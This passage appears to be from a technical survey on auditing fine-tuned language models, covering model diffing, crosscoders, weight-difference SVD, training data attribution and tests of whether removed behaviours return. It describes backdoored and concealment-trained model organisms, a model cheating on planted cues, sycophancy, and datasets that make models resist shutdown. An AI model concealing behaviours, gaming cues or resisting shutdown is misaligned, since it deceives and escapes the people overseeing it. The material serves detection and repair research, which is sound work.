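The shift is a list of several thousand numbers that people can't interpret directly, so the method translates it into text in two ways. First, it finds the words that the shift promotes, for example by inserting it into an unrelated prompt and recording which tokens the model then predicts. Second, it steers the model by adding a multiple of the shift to its activations while it writes. When steered this way, a model trained on false facts about baking answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something resembling a recipe.

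The researchers tested the method on 33 model organisms built from seven models. They gave the word lists and steered answers to an agent, which could also ask the models five questions. A grader then scored the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The comparison agents had no internal information, but the strongest could ask 50 questions.

| Agent | Named the broad aim | Gave specific details |
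|---|---|---|
| Internal differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Internal differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Prompting alone, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The method made the agent more than twice as good at naming the broad aim and about 30 times as good on details. It even worked on a model that had subliminally picked up a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. The words the shift promoted included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

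### One dictionary for both models

A new release may have changed in hundreds of unrelated ways, but an average shift combines them into a single direction. Crosscoders are meant to separate these changes. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) extended the sparse autoencoder so that one dictionary describes two models.

Let a and b be the old and new models' activations on the same text. The crosscoder gives each feature i a strength f_i for that text, which is zero for most features. It also learns two directions for the feature, u_i in the old model and v_i in the new one. Leaving out constant terms, training minimises

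‖a − Σ f_i u_i‖² + ‖b − Σ f_i v_i‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖u_i‖ + ‖v_i‖).

The first two terms measure how badly the dictionary reconstructs each model's activations. The third penalises using many features or long directions, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. After training, the auditor compares the lengths of u_i and v_i. If they are similar, the models share the feature. If the length of u_i is close to zero, the feature appears to be new.

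*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) explains why that last inference can be wrong. If a feature contributes an amount c to a model's activation on one text, the crosscoder picks the amount r that minimises (c − r)² + λr, where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The solution is r = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a feature that contributes 3 in the new model gets 2.5, while the same feature contributing 0.4 in the old model gets zero. A behaviour inherited from the old model would then appear to be new.

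A second error occurs when the old model's part of the dictionary represents the same concept with a combination of other features. Minder and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of a small Gemma model and found that these two errors affected most of the features that seemed exclusive to the chat version. Dropping the length penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the most active features removed most of the errors.

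The method is also biased towards shared features. A shared feature helps reconstruct both models, so a small dictionary will include it before an equally common exclusive one. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), exclusive features in the original experiments were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many mixed several meanings. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that this makes them hard to interpret.

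Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, try to correct the bias. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that are not shared, and add the term

‖(b − a) − Σ f_i (v_i − u_i)‖²,

where the sum runs only over the reserved features. Those features now have to account for the difference between the models, even if it is small. On ten model organisms, the researchers took the three reserved features that leaned most towards one model and steered with them. In each case they found features that turned the planted behaviour up or down. The results were about as good as the Activation Difference Lens, but training the crosscoder took some 200 million tokens. By default these included the organism's own fine-tuning data where available, which an outside auditor may not have, though leaving it out made little difference.

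A successor trained from scratch often has a different architecture, so its activations can't be subtracted from the old model's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divide a crosscoder's dictionary in advance into features exclusive to each model and features shared by both. Only the shared features can help reconstruct both models' activations. In a simulation where the concepts exclusive to each model were known, this method found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives too.

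A comparison of two real models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, used 100 million matched pairs of activations. One feature exclusive to Qwen controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one exclusive to Llama controlled claims of American superiority. Steering with these features changed the models' answers as expected, which is much better evidence of what the features do than a plausible label.

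*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) advises treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. If a feature for confessing past faults shows up only in the new model, the new model may not use it, and the old model may be able to confess by other means.

### Keeping the main direction of a weight change

When two models share an architecture and one descends from the other, an auditor can subtract their weights directly. Each layer contains large matrices of weights, and the difference ΔW between the new and old versions of one matrix can be written as a sum,

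ΔW = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the difference between two versions of a weight matrix into a sum of terms. Each term responds to one pattern q in the matrix's input by adding one pattern p to the output, and σ is the strength of the response. The post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* keeps only the term with the largest σ for each matrix and adds it back to the old model.

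The idea came from the models in AuditBench, which were first trained to have a hidden behaviour and then trained to conceal it. In most of their weight differences, one term was much larger than the others. Perhaps the largest term encoded the behaviour and the smaller ones the concealment. The post calls this speculative, as the theory of training gives no reason to expect the two to separate so neatly.

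An investigating model read each truncated model's replies to 15 prompts that invited it to confess, and then made ten guesses. It succeeded 85–98% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18–38% of the time on models that had learned from example conversations. This is probably because the method can at best undo the concealment, and the models trained on conversations had little to confess in the first place. The post reports a higher average success rate than any of AuditBench's own tools, but unlike those tools, its method requires the model from before fine-tuning.

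The method did badly on the model with 52 planted beliefs, and ordinary post-training changes far more than 52 things. The investigator identified none of the beliefs when one term was kept, and three when two or three terms were kept.

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a later conference paper on the same method, adds a variant that amplifies score differences. This variant performed about as well as truncation without needing access to the weights.

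Until recently, researchers had tested these methods on different models with different measures. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested comparisons of weights, activations and scores on the same five backdoored versions of a small Qwen model, and measured how high each method ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour. On the plain backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method. Across all 12 settings, which included models trained to leave fewer traces, the best method was a weight comparison that also estimated how later layers would transform each direction. It ranked such a word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. However, every method failed on some model built to evade it, and an auditor would not know in advance which word to look for.

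### Do planted behaviours leave unusually clear traces?

Nearly all of these results come from models fine-tuned on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning* itself argues that such models are too easy a test. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its loss a little by developing a constant bias toward baking, even on unrelated text. The Activation Difference Lens detects this bias. Real post-training covers thousands of subjects, so the model can't take this shortcut.

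The researchers tested this explanation by replacing each new model's activity along the shift with the old model's. The new models then did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of the three did better on ordinary text, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting.

They also diluted the training by adding between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents containing false facts. Even the smallest amount made the traces much fainter, and with equal amounts of each, no agent achieved an average grade above 2. Some of this loss occurred because the diluted Llama model had learned the false facts less well, so there was less to find. But the other two models still learned most of them, and their traces faded too. When the researchers applied the method to broad chat training, they found little or nothing.

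Harder tests have since answered part of this objection. Kocher and colleagues repeated the dilution experiment and found that Diff Mining gave more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, up to two ordinary texts per document. The agent also got better grades with Diff Mining. This is probably because Diff Mining can count small rises in the scores of tokens that the model would almost never write, while the Activation Difference Lens needs one strong shift. The model with 52 beliefs is also a harder test than a model trained to focus on cakes.

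Parekh tested greater dilution, using fine-tuning data in which only 1% of the examples gave harmful medical advice. The method passes the difference in activations through a sparse autoencoder, drops the features that reflect style, and measures the size of what remains. On a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, this score separated the contaminated model from cleanly fine-tuned ones almost perfectly. With 5% contamination, it worked well on three of four models, the largest of which had about 2 billion parameters. An auditor can use the score to detect that something is wrong, but not to identify the behaviour.

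The objection therefore seems right about the Activation Difference Lens but weaker against methods that use more of the available information. None of these tests resembles the months of mixed training that produce a commercial release. The best evidence on real releases comes from comparing the models' answers, as Google DeepMind's agent did, but the researchers don't know how many differences they missed.

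### Habits that both versions share

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its public release. That is plausible, because the previous version was less sycophantic. But if OpenAI had missed the problem and trained a successor that was just as sycophantic, comparing the successor with the April update would not have revealed the sycophancy.

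For example, suppose an auditor studying the flattering assistant gives 1,000 weak business plans to the base model, the old release and the new release. The figures are invented.

| Habit | Base model | Old release | New release | New minus old | New minus base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 5% | 60% | 58% | −2 points | +53 points |
| Uses a table | 1% | 1% | 14% | +13 points | +13 points |
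| Adds a legal disclaimer | 2% | 30% | 12% | −18 points | +10 points |

A comparison of the two releases would show that the new one uses more tables and fewer disclaimers. A careful comparison would leave out praise, because its 2-point change is within the sampling error for 1,000 plans. But the new release still flatters most founders, and praise is the largest difference between it and the base model.

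The same thing happens inside the models. Write the old release's activation as c + h + o and the new one's as c + h + n. Here h is the flattery, o and n are whatever is peculiar to each release, and c is everything else they have in common. Then

new − old = (c + h + n) − (c + h + o) = n − o.

The flattery disappears from the difference however large h is, so a better way of analysing the difference can't recover it.

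Each method can miss a habit shared by both versions. A language model comparing two flattering answers has no difference in flattery to describe. In Diff Mining, the score for "bold" has already risen in the old release and doesn't rise again in the new one. If the company made the new release by continuing to train the old one, the weight difference contains only the changes from the latest training. A crosscoder does represent the flattery, but as one shared feature among what may be tens of thousands, while the auditor is looking through the features exclusive to one version.

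Finding no difference between the two versions is therefore reassuring only if the old release had no unintended behaviours. If the old release flattered people and the company had tried to stop it, the comparison should show a large fall in praise. If it doesn't, the fix may have failed, but this is weak evidence because these methods also miss real differences, as they did with the gender assumption.

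### Choosing a different reference

To find an inherited behaviour, the auditor needs a reference model that doesn't have it. The base model is the obvious candidate because it predates all post-training. Researchers tested the Activation Difference Lens this way, comparing fine-tuned chat models with their base models. The agent identified false facts about as well as before, even though the difference now included all the chat training. But narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually strong traces, and a behaviour that grew out of broad training would leave much fainter ones.

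Using the base model for comparison also means sorting through everything that post-training changed, most of it deliberately. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared base and chat models for censorship of topics sensitive in China, and concluded that such a comparison can't distinguish a behaviour someone installed on purpose from any other effect of post-training. The comparison would also miss behaviours that began in pretraining, because both models would have them. Developers of closed models rarely let outsiders use the base model.

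Comparing the new model with a release from before the behaviour began leaves fewer differences to sort through. The auditor has to know roughly when the behaviour began, and the developer must still have that earlier release. If the two models have different architectures, the auditor can only compare their answers or use cross-architecture crosscoders.

A more precise reference is a control model given the same training without the suspected cause. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but normal answers. With these controls, they found that two of their apparent detections were false. For example, one method ranked the trigger as highly in a control that had seen it in training, but had no backdoor, as it did in the backdoored model. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) uses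 an equally strict pair, with the same prompts, order and random seed, and changes only whether the answers comply or refuse. Google DeepMind's models trained on different teachers' answers to the same prompts would also make good pairs. However, each control requires an extra training run, and the auditor must already suspect a cause to leave it out.

Using another developer's model for comparison requires no extra training run, and that model is unlikely to share a habit as peculiar as OpenAI's goblins. But two unrelated models differ in many harmless ways, and comparing them would not reveal a bias common to the whole industry. Every model in Facchini's audit favoured founders from elite universities, so comparing any two of them could at most have shown that one favoured those founders more.

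The easiest version to obtain for comparison is the same model with different instructions. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that its score-based method still works when a copy of the model with a safety prompt replaces the base model. This requires no second set of weights, but it can reveal only behaviours that the prompt changes.

A developer that keeps intermediate snapshots can also track how features change between them. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) trains crosscoders on many snapshots at once to follow when each feature forms and how it develops. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken and colleagues take a dictionary of features from before fine-tuning, fine-tune it along with the model, and look at which features changed. Applied across several releases, either method might show that a flattery feature grew during one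 round of post-training and stayed large afterwards. The crosscoder method has so far been applied only to pretraining, and outsiders almost never have the snapshots.

Comparing a model with a single reference hides any behaviour the two share, so the auditor does better with two references. Comparing the new release with its predecessor gives a list of recent changes. Comparing it with a clean earlier model gives a longer list, and anything that appears only on the longer list may be inherited. In the invented example, this would identify praise for weak plans. The auditor can then measure that behaviour with an ordinary behavioural test, which examines the new release on its own and would show its 58% directly.

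## Tracing a behaviour to the data that caused it

A behavioural test can show that the new release praises 58% of weak plans, but not why. If the company could find the training examples that caused this, it could delete them and retrain. A low rate in the retrained model would then be easier to believe, because the cause would be gone. Researchers call the search for those examples training data attribution.

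Tracing a behaviour to a training example means asking what the model would do if it had trained on everything except that example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) treats attribution as a prediction that a model trained without the identified examples will no longer show the behaviour. Testing a million examples one at a time would take a million training runs, so most methods estimate the answer from an existing model.

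### Estimating influence from gradients

The usual estimate, an influence function, considers what would happen if one example counted slightly more. Let θ be the weights that minimise the average loss over the training data, and give example z a small extra weight ε. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the weights must shift by an amount Δθ that satisfies

HΔθ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, which gives Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).

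Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. The matrix of second derivatives, H, describes how steeply the average loss rises when the weights move in each direction. If f(θ) measures the behaviour, then the influence of z, as Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, write it, is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z).

Training on z moves the weights, and the rest of the data limits this movement more in some directions than in others. The score I(z) is positive if the resulting movement strengthens the behaviour. With N equally weighted examples, deleting z means setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −I(z)/N. The predicted change from deleting a group is the sum of the predicted changes for its members.

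The measure f must be a differentiable function of the weights, as *Concept Influence* (2026) specifies. "Flatters founders" isn't one, so researchers use something like the average log-probability of a set of flattering replies instead. For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. EK-FAC, a common approximation, makes the calculation feasible partly by treating each layer separately.

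### Matching directions in the model's activity

A method that compares activations takes less compute and requires no gradients. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests this method on Olmo 2 7B, an open model with published training data and intermediate snapshots. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the request included a formatting instruction. For example, the snapshots from before and after DPO both refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When "no more than 50 words" was added to the request, the post-DPO snapshot complied in 95% of attempts and the pre-DPO snapshot in none.

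The researchers collected 150 such prompts and passed both models' responses through the earlier model. For each prompt, they averaged the activations over each response and subtracted the refusal's average from the compliant response's. The mean of these differences is a direction b, the probe. For each pair in the DPO data, they calculated a similar difference d between the response labelled better and the one labelled worse. The pair's score is

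b · d / (‖b‖‖d‖),

which is close to 1 if the pair pushes the model towards the behaviour and close to −1 if it pushes the other way. In the highest-scoring pairs, the "better" response complied with a harmful request and the "worse" one refused.

Once the researchers had the probe, scoring all 378,000 pairs cost about $30 in computing time. A gradient-based method cost about $320, and a judge model that rated the toxicity of each response cost $500.

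### Why the real check is to retrain

An attribution score can look accurate for the wrong reason. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) used RL to strengthen a small Qwen model's planted habit of answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Some early rollouts earned a bonus for containing "QZXBT", so the cause was known. Gradient-based scores identified those rollouts more than four times as well as chance, but so did a ranking by gradient size alone, which contains no information about the habit. GRPO gets no gradient from a group of responses with equal rewards, and the bonus made rewards unequal, so large gradients marked the steps where the model was learning anything at all.

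Deleting the suspected data and retraining gave clearer evidence of the cause. In a closely matched setup, deleting the rollouts that had earned the bonus lowered the habit's rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while deleting the same number of other rollouts had no effect. OpenAI's audit of the rewards behind its models' goblin habit did not report a check of this kind.

When Goodfire retrained the model without the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, harmful responses fell by 63%. Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on those pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at maths. Twenty models had written the responses in the data. Goodfire ranked these models in four ways, each of which gave a different worst four, and tried removing every pair that involved those four. The best of the four attempts reduced harmful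 responses by 84%.

Such disagreement also makes attribution easy to misuse. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. Retraining results are harder to cherry-pick, provided the developer reports every run.

The main drawback is the amount of training required. Testing four methods on seven traits, with two amounts of deletion, takes 56 training runs, not counting random controls. Developers of large models could probably do this only with small versions of their models, and would have to assume that the results carry over to the full-size ones.

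### Filtering that barely worked

Rosser and Lee ran an experiment of this kind for *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026). They used LoRA to fine-tune a version of Olmo 3 7B that had not yet been through post-training, on about 25,000 examples, or 1% of its SFT data. Then they studied seven traits that the fine-tuned model showed more strongly:

- using bold text and other formatting
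- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

They scored every example for each trait using EK-FAC, a probe, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and a judge model. They then deleted the highest-scoring 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with that of deleting the same number of examples at random. For most traits, no method did significantly better than random deletion. Only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet deleting the 10% that scored highest for this trait didn't make the model use that combination any less.

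Refusal was the clear exception, and deleting the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced it. The probe also seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but the retrained model in that case had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on every trait.

The methods did work when the researchers knew the cause. The researchers mixed 6,000 ordinary chats with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misaligned when it is trained on them. They then used each method to choose 6,000 of the 12,000 to delete.

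| Method | Share of risky examples deleted | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Judge model | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Rosser and Lee's best guess is that many of the traits belonged to an assistant persona that the model learned before SFT, and that almost any SFT brings this persona out. When they fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, every trait except refusal appeared, though formatting and validating feelings were weaker. Adding the highest-ranked refusal examples to the coding data brought refusal back. When they removed every bold marker from the full training set and retrained the model, it used bold just as often.

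This explanation doesn't cover validating feelings, which SFT seemed to have really taught the model but which persisted despite filtering. The short fine-tuning also produced a poor assistant, with 49% of its answers usable compared with 98% for the published Olmo model. The results of a full training run might depend more on what is in the data.

### What separates the cases

Goodfire used DPO data, whereas Rosser and Lee filtered SFT data, and this difference might explain Goodfire's success. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against this explanation. Blank, Ying and colleagues applied nearly the same probe method to Olmo 3's DPO data to reduce a form of sycophancy in which the model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. DPO had raised the rate of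 this behaviour from 12% to 32%.

| Behaviour | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests (Goodfire) | Delete 30,000 of 378,000 pairs | Down 63% |
| Complying with harmful requests (Goodfire) | Swap labels on 30,000 pairs | Down 78% |
| Abandoning correct answers (Blank and colleagues) | Delete 60,000 of 260,000 pairs | Little change |
| Abandoning correct answers (Blank and colleagues) | Swap labels on all 125,000 pairs from one source | 0.6%, against 35% with the original labels |
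| Refusing harmful requests (Rosser and Lee) | Delete 10% or 25% of examples | Reduced |
| Most other traits (Rosser and Lee) | Delete 10% or 25% of examples | Similar to random deletion |

Filtering worked when some examples openly showed the behaviour and that stage of training had introduced it. Both successes concern refusal, where an example either complies or doesn't. Blank and colleagues found no open examples of the behaviour they studied. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn, and none of the 11 in which the user corrected a fact showed the model giving in to a false objection. Bold text is easy to see in the data, but the model had probably learned to use it at an earlier stage.

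The sycophancy came from a difference between two teachers. In the 125,000 pairs with the largest effect, Qwen3-32B wrote every "better" response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every "worse" one. The larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic, and DPO moved the student towards it and away from the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues repeated the training with 15 pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Swapping all the labels wouldn't be a practical fix, because it would teach the student to prefer the weaker model's answers.

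Rewriting examples can also work where deleting them doesn't. Luo and colleagues wanted to change how often four models declined to answer unanswerable questions, so they used EK-FAC to select 2.5% of each model's SFT data. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in them changed the behaviour as intended in all four models.

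They got similar results for refusing harmful requests, which they tested only on Olmo 2 7B. Deleting the examples that supposedly did most to support refusal lowered the model's score on one safety test only from 0.84 to 0.83, while rewriting those examples to comply lowered it to 0.42. Rewriting random examples instead lowered it to 0.63, so about half of the drop didn't depend on which examples the method chose. A rewritten example teaches the model something new, so its effect isn't evidence that the original caused the behaviour. Swapping in another teacher's responses, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini's date confusion, has the same limitation.

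### When many subsets are each enough

*LMD3* (2024) points out that attribution usually assumes the responsible examples are a small part of the training data. If that is wrong, even a perfect method can fail.

Suppose the flattering assistant's training data contains 10,000 examples that praise weak plans, and any 500 of them are enough to teach the habit. Deleting one leaves 9,999, so each example's true influence is zero. Adding up these influences would wrongly predict that deleting all 10,000 changes nothing. A method that ranks examples differently might find 90% of them, but the remaining 1,000 would still be twice as many as it takes to teach the habit.

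The sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied seems to come from far more training pairs than are needed to produce it. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced as much of it as the full dataset of 260,000, so deleting 60,000 pairs would probably still leave enough. They conclude that a developer could remove over 70% of the data without affecting the behaviour. That figure may be slightly too high, because they drew the 75,000 pairs from the part of the data with the strongest effect.

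Repetition also makes the responsible examples harder to find. Yu and colleagues taught a Qwen model invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. As the number rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 70% to 45%. For TRAK, another gradient-based method, it fell from about 90% to below 10%. One problem is that SFT's gradient for a token scales with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so the documents that taught a well-learned fact get very low scores. Removing this factor and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points.

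Recovering more of the responsible examples won't help if the few left in the data are still enough to cause the behaviour. The developer then has to change something shared by every subset that can cause it, such as the teacher model or the reward. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar levels of sycophancy. When they trained only on pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models, sycophancy rose less than half as much as with the full dataset.

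### Predicting side effects from the data

Developers would also like to know what a dataset will teach a model before they train on it. Anthropic discovered only after releasing Claude Opus 4.7 that data meant to teach business skills had made the model less honest. It left this training out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes the newer model as markedly more honest when working as an agent, but somewhat more vulnerable to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads). The training had also covered robustness against adversarial agents, so removing it may have made the model more vulnerable. The two releases differ in other ways too, so it is not certain that the omission caused either change.

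To study many such surprises, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues searched for datasets that look ordinary but cause an unexpected behaviour (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026). In one method, a language model wrote short descriptions of possible datasets and generated about 150 examples from each. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on each set of examples and measured the target behaviour. They kept the descriptions that increased the behaviour and that judge models rated as natural and unlikely to have that effect. The language model then made small changes to these descriptions, and the researchers repeated the process.

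Another method used RL to train a generator to rewrite real examples. Two more, based on subliminal learning, instructed a teacher model to have the trait and used it either to write responses or to select existing ones. A stronger judge then rechecked the 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 still raised their target behaviour above its normal rate.

The eight target behaviours included recommending self-harm, resisting shutdown and acting distressed. One dataset consisted of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it answered criticism with repeated apologies. The researchers also tried the datasets on five other models, and 72% of them worked on all five.

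Ye and colleagues then asked 21 machine learning researchers to read datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so a random guess would be right half the time. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 86%. However, 67% of the datasets made models resist shutdown, so anyone who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, a random guess would be right 12.5% of the time, while the researchers were right in 21% of trials and GPT-5.6 Sol in 57%.

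A developer who reads a dataset and sees nothing suspicious therefore has only weak evidence that it is harmless. Real training data may be easier to judge, since the researchers selected most of these datasets because their effects were hard to predict. Many of the side effects were also modest, and some did not recur when Ye and colleagues trained on the same data again.

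## Testing whether a removal lasts

Even if the company never finds the examples that taught its assistant to flatter, it can test the repair by training the repaired model further and checking whether the flattery comes back. It copies the repaired weights, trains the copy on 6,000 bookkeeping problems, and pauses after every 1,000 to ask the copy about 200 weak business plans. Testing at intervals would reveal whether the rate of flattery rises and then falls again before training ends.

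### What to train on

The bookkeeping problems represent the further training that the model will probably get from the company or its customers. They contain no flattery, so if the model starts flattering again after training on them, that would suggest the old habit had remained.

If the flattery doesn't return, we can conclude less. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), researchers edited a model so that it stopped completing a secret it had memorised. Fifty steps of training on other text from the same domain left the secret's probability below 0.3%. Training on the secret itself restored it in one to three steps, depending on which weights the researchers had edited. A classifier that read the model's internal activity could identify the secret throughout, so the edit had passed the test of training on other text without removing the secret.

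*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can restore forgotten content even when the data doesn't overlap with that content, and attributes this to similar syntax. Retraining the assistant on glowing restaurant reviews might therefore be a harder test of the removal than retraining it on bookkeeping, although neither dataset mentions a business plan.

Retraining the model on the original bad data is an even harsher test. Any model would eventually learn to flatter from that data, so the result can be informative only if auditors compare how quickly the flattery returns with how quickly a model that never flattered learns it.

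### Retraining a model that cheats on a cue

He and colleagues put repaired models through both kinds of training. Their first model organism cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor chose (E). They made it by training GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on 2,000 questions, 80% of which had a cue pointing to a wrong option. The example response mentions the cue partway through, continues as if reasoning normally, and then gives the planted answer.

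To measure cheating, the researchers asked 200 new questions with and without a cue. Among the questions the model got right without the cue, they counted how often the cue switched its answer to the planted one. The model organism's rate was 70.3%. They repaired it with another 1,000 cued questions, then retrained the repaired models on either the original cheating examples or 6,000 worked reasoning problems unrelated to cues.

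| Repair method | After repair | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL, the researchers' own method, gave the lowest rate at every stage, and the unrelated problems raised that rate by only about two percentage points.

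The rise from 5.9% to 11.1% after SFT is weak evidence that the suppression wore off, because it rests on few questions and has another possible explanation. The model answered somewhat over half of the 200 questions correctly without a cue, so the two rates correspond to about 7 and 12 questions, averaged over three runs. The untouched GPT-OSS-20B already cheated on 26.1% of questions without being taught to, so training on the reasoning problems may have returned the model to its earlier habit of trusting hints without reviving the planted one. Distinguishing the two explanations would require training the untouched model on the same problems, and He and colleagues don't report this for the cued task.

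The results with cheating examples have the same gap. A rough comparison is possible because the organism is the untouched model after three passes through 2,000 mostly cued examples. That training took it to 70.3%, while 2,000 examples took the SFT-repaired model to 35.5%. If both rounds of training were about as long, the repaired model was harder to corrupt than the untouched one.

He and colleagues also check that a repair preserves general ability, because a method can reduce cheating while making the model much less accurate. On Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-4B, they tried gradient ascent, which runs SFT's weight updates in reverse on the cheating examples. It produced the lowest cheating rate of any method, 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the cued questions correctly.

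### How PEARL works

Safety training can be shallow because a model that rarely starts a bad response gets no training in recovering from one. Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL) addresses this by starting the bad response for the model.

1. Before the repair, the researchers sample 50 responses to each training question from the organism and keep the ones that cheat.
2. For each question they set up three starting points. One is blank, and the other two are openings from the saved cheating responses, cut off at a random point within the first 256 tokens.
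3. The model under repair writes four continuations from each starting point. A continuation earns +1 for the correct answer and −1 for the planted one, and the researchers discard any that end in some other wrong answer.
4. They compare each continuation only with others from the same starting point, and train the model only on the words it wrote itself.

They can also run a short round of SFT before the RL.

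The comparison in the last step uses GRPO's formula, with a separate average and standard deviation for each starting point. If all four continuations from the blank start are honest, their rewards are equal, so the model would learn nothing from this question under ordinary GRPO. Now suppose the model starts from an opening that ends "I'll follow this signal", and one of its four continuations recovers while the other three cheat. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. The recovery gets an advantage of (1 + 0.5)/0.87 ≈ 1.7 and each cheating continuation gets about −0.6, so the update makes recovery more likely.

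The model seems to need practice on its own continuations, because seeing dishonest openings isn't enough by itself. The researchers also tried a supervised version, which took the same kind of openings and appended a fixed change of mind followed by a correct answer. The resulting model's cheating rate rose from 8.4% to 35.4% after 2,000 cheating examples, no better than plain SFT.

The comparison with GRPO is less well controlled because, in the cued task, PEARL used up to three times as many rollouts and GRPO gave a small penalty to the wrong answers that PEARL discarded. In the second task, described next, the researchers gave GRPO as many rollouts as PEARL, and the removal still lasted longer with PEARL.

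### Misbehaviour without a cue

The second organism has no cue to target. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 29.5% of the time. They repaired it with 500 general safety questions that Claude Opus had answered, then trained the repaired models on insecure code again. This time they also gave the untouched model the same training.

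| Starting model | No insecure code | 2,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Repaired by SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Repaired by GRPO after brief SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Repaired by PEARL after brief SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The model in the first row never had the tendency, yet its rate rose much further than the SFT model's, which reached 14.8%. Without that comparison, the SFT model's rise would look like an old tendency resurfacing. The safety examples apparently gave even the SFT model some protection against insecure code.

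The same row makes PEARL's result harder to interpret. A rate that stays below 2% through 18,000 bad examples is very useful to a developer. It is evidence that the model resists learning this behaviour, which is different from having no trace of it. To tell the two apart, the researchers could give the untouched model the same PEARL training and see whether it resists equally well.

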